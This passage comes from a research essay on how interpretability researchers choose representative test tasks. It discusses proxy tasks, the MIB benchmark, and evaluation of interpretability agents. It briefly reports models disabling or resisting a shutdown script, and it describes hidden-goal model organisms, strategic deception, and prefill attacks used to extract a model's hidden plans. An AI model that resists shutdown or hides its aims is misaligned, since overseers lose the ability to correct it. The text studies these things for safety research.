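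Studying realistic settings doesn't guarantee that findings will transfer either. Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first, and it always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given that instruction.

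### When the metric replaces understanding

Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers who take the pragmatic approach judge their work on two criteria, understanding a model and changing what it does, and that the second will crowd out the first. Studying internals takes extra work, and researchers who do it have to compete with those who use methods that ignore internals. The projects that survive will be those that improved a metric, whether or not anyone learned much from them.

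Google DeepMind accepts that a proxy task can mislead. For instance, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. But the team argues that a proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. A proxy task can also involve predicting what an intervention will do. These answers are sensible, though the team admits that some solutions to the hidden-goal exercise were essentially clever searches of the training data.

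The Claude audit shows how hard it is to interpret a metric without understanding the model. Researchers subtracted a direction that might have contained a concept related to misbehaviour. If it did, subtracting it could have caused the misconduct that doing so seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind thinks this is unlikely but says researchers should check for it. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the audit, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research.

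Yogesh's prediction could be tested by asking researchers who have improved a metric to predict what their model will do on new kinds of input. If they did as well as researchers who had set out to explain the model, there would be much less reason to worry about losing understanding.

### Whether today's problems resemble tomorrow's

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post agreed with judging work by practical tasks but disagreed about which tasks to use. Future models may detect when people are testing them and may hide their aims, so ordinary problems with current models could be poor stand-ins for the problems of future ones. The commenter preferred model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a problem they expect in future models.

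Prefill attacks illustrate the disagreement. A researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This works well on current models, but the commenter thought that was partly because they don't check for it. Researchers could teach a model about prefill attacks and test whether methods that read its activations then do better than prefilling. This might reverse the ranking of methods found on ordinary models.

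One of the post's authors replied that a model organism is fine for testing one specific thing that researchers expect in future models. The author doubted that open-ended exploration of a model organism would reveal much about other models, and preferred to study a real model whenever one already shows the problem. The commenter largely agreed about exploration but still wanted more work on methods for using model organisms.

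Researchers could test whether a model organism or an ordinary model better predicts which methods will work on the next generation of models. They could rank several methods on each, wait for a newer model that shows the behaviour naturally, and compare both rankings with how the methods perform on it. If the ordinary model's ranking held up better, the case for model organisms would be weaker. The comparison could also include a toy task, which is artificial in much the same way as a model organism, though researchers usually choose toy tasks because they are tractable, not because they resemble a future problem.

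### Whether anyone can plan a discovery

Other critics think that asking for any proxy task will steer people away from the most important findings. Richard Ngo commented on the post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. David Bau (2025) makes a similar point in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Galileo's telescope had an obvious military use in spotting distant ships, but he discovered the moons of Jupiter by pointing it at the sky, where it had no such use.

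A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he already cared whether the Earth moves around the Sun. Bau agreed and revised the essay. With that correction, the story supports curiosity about a well-chosen question, which is closer to what Google DeepMind recommends. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to do it, but complains that too many researchers already prefer such work. It suggests checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is productive.

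Tracing the origins of widely used findings would provide some evidence. If most began as attempts to solve a specified task, Ngo's objection would be much weaker. The Claude audit is an awkward case for a strict version of the pragmatic view because, by Google DeepMind's own account, it began with someone wondering what would happen if they steered the model. However, that person was exploring a frontier model, not a toy model.

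### Small models as a route to large ones

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal that Google DeepMind gave up. He argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody will know when it is about to fail. He compares relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings at random until the problem goes away. He also rejects the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback, because researchers can measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient. The strictest measures are so demanding that every current technique scores zero.

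Gao sees progress on somewhat weaker measures. The IOI circuit needs 26 heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs. His team has explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also used a harder ablation test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of over prompts for the same task. However, the team found these circuits in new models it had trained to have few connections. This shows that researchers can build a small model that is easier to explain, but not that they can explain an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

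He expects that understanding small models will help explain larger ones. A fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, would reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to explain, which would in turn help with the next larger model. One commenter doubted that anyone could fully explain a capable model, because it absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in mind. The commenter added that if the aim is only to give better-supported answers to particular questions, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic aim. Another asked whether every small region of possible inputs might have a good explanation even if no single explanation covers them all. Rai and colleagues' results on variants of a single task make that a serious possibility.

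Gao's argument for starting with small models depends on patterns found in one model reducing the work of studying the next, larger one. Otherwise, there would be little reason to start small. If the patterns do help, researchers should be able to measure the reduction in work well before they reach a frontier model.

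## Criteria for choosing a representative test task

Researchers who favour starting with simple tasks need ones whose solutions carry over to larger problems, while those who favour starting from a practical goal need a measurable task that tracks that goal. Published advice covers only part of how to choose such tasks. For example, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability work by whether its explanations are faithful, complete, stable, causally valid and understandable to people. These criteria assess the explanation, so it could do well on all five even if the task isn't representative of any others.

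### Five ways a mechanism can recur

Trott lists five respects in which a mechanism found in one model might recur in others. Suppose researchers have found attention heads that do a certain job. They could then make any of these claims:

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Function | Heads that do this job exist in every model tested |
| Position | They sit about halfway through the layers |
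| Development | They appear once a model has trained on about 2 billion tokens |
| Relation | They sit in the layer straight after heads that do some other job |
| Configuration | They occupy a particular region of the model's weights |

Trott tested two of these claims on heads that attend to the previous token, across nine training runs of each of four Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but often in different layers. So a finding can transfer in one respect but not another, even between models that differ only in random seed. The study measured where the heads attend, but not whether the models use them.

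The framework is for comparing models, but much of it also works for comparing two tasks in one model. A researcher can ask whether the same heads do both tasks, or whether the model learned both at about the same time. If the model learned the test task long before the target behaviour, the mechanism for the test task can't be enough to produce the target behaviour. The Pythia developers publish copies of their models from many stages of training, so researchers can check the timing without training a model themselves.

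Trott also suggests looking for mechanisms whose function is close to the training objective of predicting the next token, instead of starting from human concepts. Induction heads are the main example. The countdown heads also fit, since a model predicts text better if it can tell when a line or table cell is about to end.

### How one benchmark chose its tasks

Mueller and colleagues chose four tasks for MIB to cover a range of reasoning types, difficulty and answer formats. They included the names task and two-digit arithmetic because researchers had already studied them heavily. They also included two sets of multiple-choice questions that researchers had studied less, because if everyone works on the same few tasks, methods may improve only on those. One set asks for the colour of an object described in the prompt. The other, ARC, contains school science questions that developers also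 use to test language models.

The benchmark covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus a small model the researchers trained to contain a known circuit for the names task. GPT-2 small, the model used in much of the early research, answered 92% of the names prompts correctly but at most 9% of the prompts in any of the other three tasks, so it is no use for those tasks.

Half of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. It scores each method by how far its circuits' faithfulness is from 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is perfect. Random circuits score about 0.7. The table gives the results in Llama-3.1 8B for three methods that estimate each connection's effect from gradients.

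| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Object colours | Science (easy) | Science (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

On the two familiar tasks, all three methods look almost perfect and perform about equally well. On the science questions they do much worse, and one has about twice the error of the others or more. Testing only on names and sums would have missed this. The result also depends on the model, since all three methods scored 0.04 on the easy science questions in Gemma-2 2B.

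The other half tests whether a method can find a particular intermediate value, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. Researchers replace the activations thought to hold the carry with those from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If they have found the right activations, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. A method that trains directions to encode the value did best overall. SAE latents did no better than neurons (the individual entries of the activation vector). For the answer letter in the easy science questions, latents averaged 70% across the layers of Gemma-2 2B, and neurons averaged 82%. In Llama, latents averaged 74% and neurons 85%.

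No method reliably found the carried 1. The best result was 66% in Llama, and the results in Gemma were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent the carried 1, which would fit the evidence that Llama adds with Fourier features. If a task designer assumes that a model solves a task the way a person would, researchers may end up looking for a value that the model doesn't represent.

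### When the answer is already public

A standard task also has a standard answer, which has become a problem now that researchers use language models to do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits without saying what each component does. The agent ran its own experiments and proposed a role for each component. GPT-5 then matched these proposals to the published descriptions. By this measure, the agent looked competitive with human experts.

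The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit. It listed the heads by layer and number, with their roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. None of this was obvious from the agent's work, because its output didn't mention recognising the task, most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper, and it still made mistakes.

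Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the agent's experimental results to see how much it relied on memory. Its accuracy changed little until more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. It is less clear why moderate scrambling had little effect. The agent may have filled the gaps from memory, or it may still have been able to see the pattern.

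Keeping an answer out of the training data would not always stop a model from guessing it. Claude gave no sign of knowing the study of entity tracking, but it could guess an algorithm close to the published one. Few tasks are well studied, and their algorithms are simple enough to guess.

The published answer may also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but on 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected the label would have lost marks. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents may also rely on memorised conclusions when they replicate a known result. It recommends rerunning the code and then testing whether the finding holds on a new model, new data or a related task.

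### Eight criteria

The criteria below are a new proposal. Each responds to a specific failure or success in the research on circuits, probes and SAEs, but nobody has tested them as a set. They would be of little use if findings from tasks that meet most of them transferred no better than findings from other tasks. A representative test task should have:

1. Inputs that come from the target behaviour, or that researchers have checked against it. When Dunefsky and colleagues searched ordinary text for countdowns, they found tweets and table cells, which they had not thought to put in a template.
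2. Variation in format, position and length. Steering a web agent worked less well once researchers changed the layout of its prompt.
3. Enough mistakes by the model. IOI circuits matched nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but less than half of its wrong ones.
4. A test for more than one mechanism. A single circuit can score well on a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding, although the model handles them differently.
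5. Answers longer than one token. By the time a model wrote "98" after "7 × 14", it had already made its mistake.
6. A holdout (data set aside for the final test) that researchers choose in advance. Results on short prompts did little to show which of Google's probes would fail on long ones.
7. A comparison with cheap predictors that ignore the mechanism. For sums written in words, Llama's uncertainty about its next token predicted its mistakes better than the circuit for numeric sums did.
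8. An answer that nobody has published. Otherwise an agent may recite it, as Claude could with the IOI circuit.

The number of model mistakes a test task needs depends on how precise the result has to be. Ravulapalli and colleagues decided in advance to report their probe's accuracy on a model's mistakes only if they expected at least 30 mistakes. With 30 mistakes, an accuracy estimate of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Two of their 16 models fell short. Qwen2.5-14B made only about four mistakes in 200 prompts, so they would have needed about 1,400 prompts to get 30. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* leaves out MIB's addition and object-colour tasks because they contained only seven and five mistakes respectively. If a circuit reproduced four of seven mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be between 18% and 90%.

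A useful holdout differs from the original data in a way that matters for the target. MIB's hidden test set for the names task has new names and objects, which is a fair check against memorising particular words, but the prompts are still one sentence long. Researchers should also avoid using the holdout to make any choices. Ravulapalli and colleagues used one part of their data to train each probe, another to pick the layer, and kept the third for results. In 10 of the 16 models, the chosen layer changed with the random seed, so picking it on the test data would have favoured layers that scored well by chance. Bai and colleagues describe an agent that reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, while a rerun gave 0.72. The agent had scored only a subset of the examples, which happened to make the circuit look worse but could as easily have made it look better.

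### Where the criteria conflict

No task can fully satisfy all eight criteria. The most serious conflict is between realistic inputs and clean counterfactuals. In the names task, a researcher can swap one name and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible on a live website. Researchers are usually less certain about what a patch has changed when the inputs are more realistic.

The need for a task on which the model makes some mistakes conflicts with the need for one it can do well. Mueller and colleagues say that a model should generally be able to do a task well before anyone analyses its method, and the half of MIB that looks for intermediate values excludes every prompt the model gets wrong. A task that the model gets right about 80% of the time would probably provide enough correct answers and enough mistakes.

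Long answers are hard to score simply. One compromise is to let the model write the whole answer but score only one decision within it, such as which person it names. The explanation then covers only that decision.

The best argument for simple tasks is that researchers know the right answer. A task with an unpublished answer can keep this advantage if the people who set the test know the answer and the people taking it don't. The setters could train a small network to use a mechanism of their choice, as Mueller and colleagues did for the names task, and keep the mechanism secret. But a planted mechanism may be tidier than one that a network learns by itself.

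Which criteria a researcher can drop depends on the kind of transfer that matters. Someone who needs a probe to keep working can skip the test for several mechanisms but still needs a comparison with a simpler detector, which might be enough. Someone who plans to edit particular heads needs the test for several mechanisms but can skip the comparison.

### Five familiar tasks

A task can be representative only of a particular target. Each task below is scored on how well it represents one target: the names task for keeping track of people in ordinary prose, modular addition for arithmetic in language models, first letters for how SAEs represent concepts in general, the countdown task for control of length in ordinary writing, and the web-agent task for how agents choose actions. The scores are judgements about the published studies, and others might reasonably score some tasks differently.

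| Criterion | Names (IOI) | Modular addition | First letters | Countdown | Web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs from the target | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Varied format, position and length | Partly | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Enough mistakes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test for several mechanisms | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Long answers | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
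| Holdout chosen in advance | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Cheap comparison | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Unpublished answer | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings need explaining. GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake on the names task, but researchers can generate as many prompts as they need to collect enough mistakes. The first-letter task is rated "partly" for having an unpublished answer because the spellings are already known, but nobody has catalogued the latents of a newly trained SAE. The countdown and web-agent studies tested their findings on new kinds of input, though as later experiments rather than as a holdout.

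Modular addition has the most complete explanation of the five tasks but fully meets only one criterion. The web-agent task fully meets four, but nobody has found a circuit for it. This trade-off is partly unavoidable, because much of what makes a task representative also makes it hard to explain. The countdown task may be the best compromise, because the model writes a whole sentence but the behaviour depends on a single quantity that researchers can patch.

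### From a sentence to a contract

Instead of looking for one ideal task, researchers can start with a simple one and move towards the target in steps:

1. Name the target behaviour precisely enough to say what would count as a mistake.
2. List the ways in which the test task differs from it.
3. Build intermediate tasks that each change one of these differences.
4. Write down what the explanation predicts for each task.
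5. Run the tests and record where the predictions fail.

Suppose the target is answering questions about a long supply contract. *SerenAI* (2026), which recommends a set of tests for language models in legal work, lists what a model must track in a contract: who the parties are, what each must do, and any exceptions, notice periods, renewals and grounds for termination. Real contracts can also contradict themselves. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether models notice such problems, includes deadlines that conflict between sections and terms whose meaning changes from one section to another.

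The test task could be entity binding in one sentence: "The Supplier insures the goods and the Carrier inspects them. Who inspects them?" Earlier studies found that, with two or three such pairs, models retrieve the answer by its position in the list. The next table lists changes to this task, one at a time, with the prediction that existing findings support for each.

| Change | Prediction |
|---|---|
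| Twenty parties and duties | Position decides the answer near the start and end of the list, but not in the middle |
| "What must the Carrier do?" instead of "Who inspects them?" | In the middle of the list, the model relies more on the party's name and less on a stored pointer to the answer |
| Pages of standard clauses between the duties | The party's name has less influence, and position becomes vague in the first half |
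| Meeting minutes or a specification instead of plain sentences | The mechanisms stay the same |
| "The party named in clause 2" instead of "the Carrier" | The model finds the right clause but sometimes picks the wrong party |
| A later clause that reassigns a duty | No definite prediction |
| A full answer with deadlines and exceptions | The mechanisms predict which duty the model names, but not the rest |

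The first three predictions come from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose evidence for the second is especially clear. They used groups of three items, such as a person, a food and a drink, and removed the term for the name-based (lexical) mechanism from their formula. This barely changed the formula's score when the question asked for the first item in a group (from 0.95 to 0.94), but lowered it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the question asked for the last item. Some earlier studies asked only about the last item, so they could not have found this difference.

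The prediction about format is weaker because it extrapolates from 12 ways of phrasing a sentence to whole types of document. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on making language models cheaper to run, shows how to build suitable test material. Its synthetic documents contain long runs of records with the same fields, and the same records appear in seven formats, including memos, support tickets and meeting minutes. The questions refer to records indirectly because the developers had seen models find the right part of a long document but connect the reference to the wrong event. Starting from what goes wrong in the target, instead of what a researcher happens to think of, is a good way to compile the list of differences.

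The three mechanisms do not fully explain how a model handles a contract that reassigns a duty. Suppose clause 4 makes the Carrier responsible for inspections and clause 19 transfers them to the Supplier. Both parties are now paired with "inspects", and none of the mechanisms includes a rule that the later clause wins, so a model that answers correctly must be doing something more. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe also failed on overwritten pairings, and on pairings that hold only within a stated part of the text. Contracts contain many of both, so a researcher should probably expect the first serious failure there.

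For each change, the researcher needs matched pairs of contracts, for instance with two parties' duties swapped. Insurance and inspection duties can be swapped, but a contract in which the buyer manufactures the goods and the factory pays for them would not look real. The researcher also needs about 30 mistakes per task and some real contracts, perhaps all the leases, set aside before starting.

A prediction is a better test of whether one understands a mechanism if a simple rule of thumb wouldn't lead to the same prediction. Google DeepMind suggests checking one's understanding by predicting how a small change to the prompt will change the model's behaviour. One might predict that moving a misread clause from the middle of the contract to the end will correct the answer, but anyone who has heard that models overlook the middle of long documents would predict the same thing without knowing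 any mechanism. A better prediction is about which wrong answer the model gives, which that rule of thumb doesn't cover. If the position signal is vague, the model's mistakes should mostly name parties from neighbouring clauses.

Changing one thing at a time shows which difference breaks the explanation, but it can miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. After any single change to the task, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe still detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence did in all six models, but after two changes together it did so in only five. So after testing each change separately, researchers should combine them, adding one at a time until the task resembles a real contract.

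Different kinds of transfer may fail at different stages. A probe for the responsible party might still work after researchers add fifty pages of standard clauses, even if the model has switched to another mechanism. If every intermediate task goes as predicted but the explanation still fails on the leases, the list of differences was incomplete. Researchers can look for the missing differences by examining the model's mistakes on the leases.
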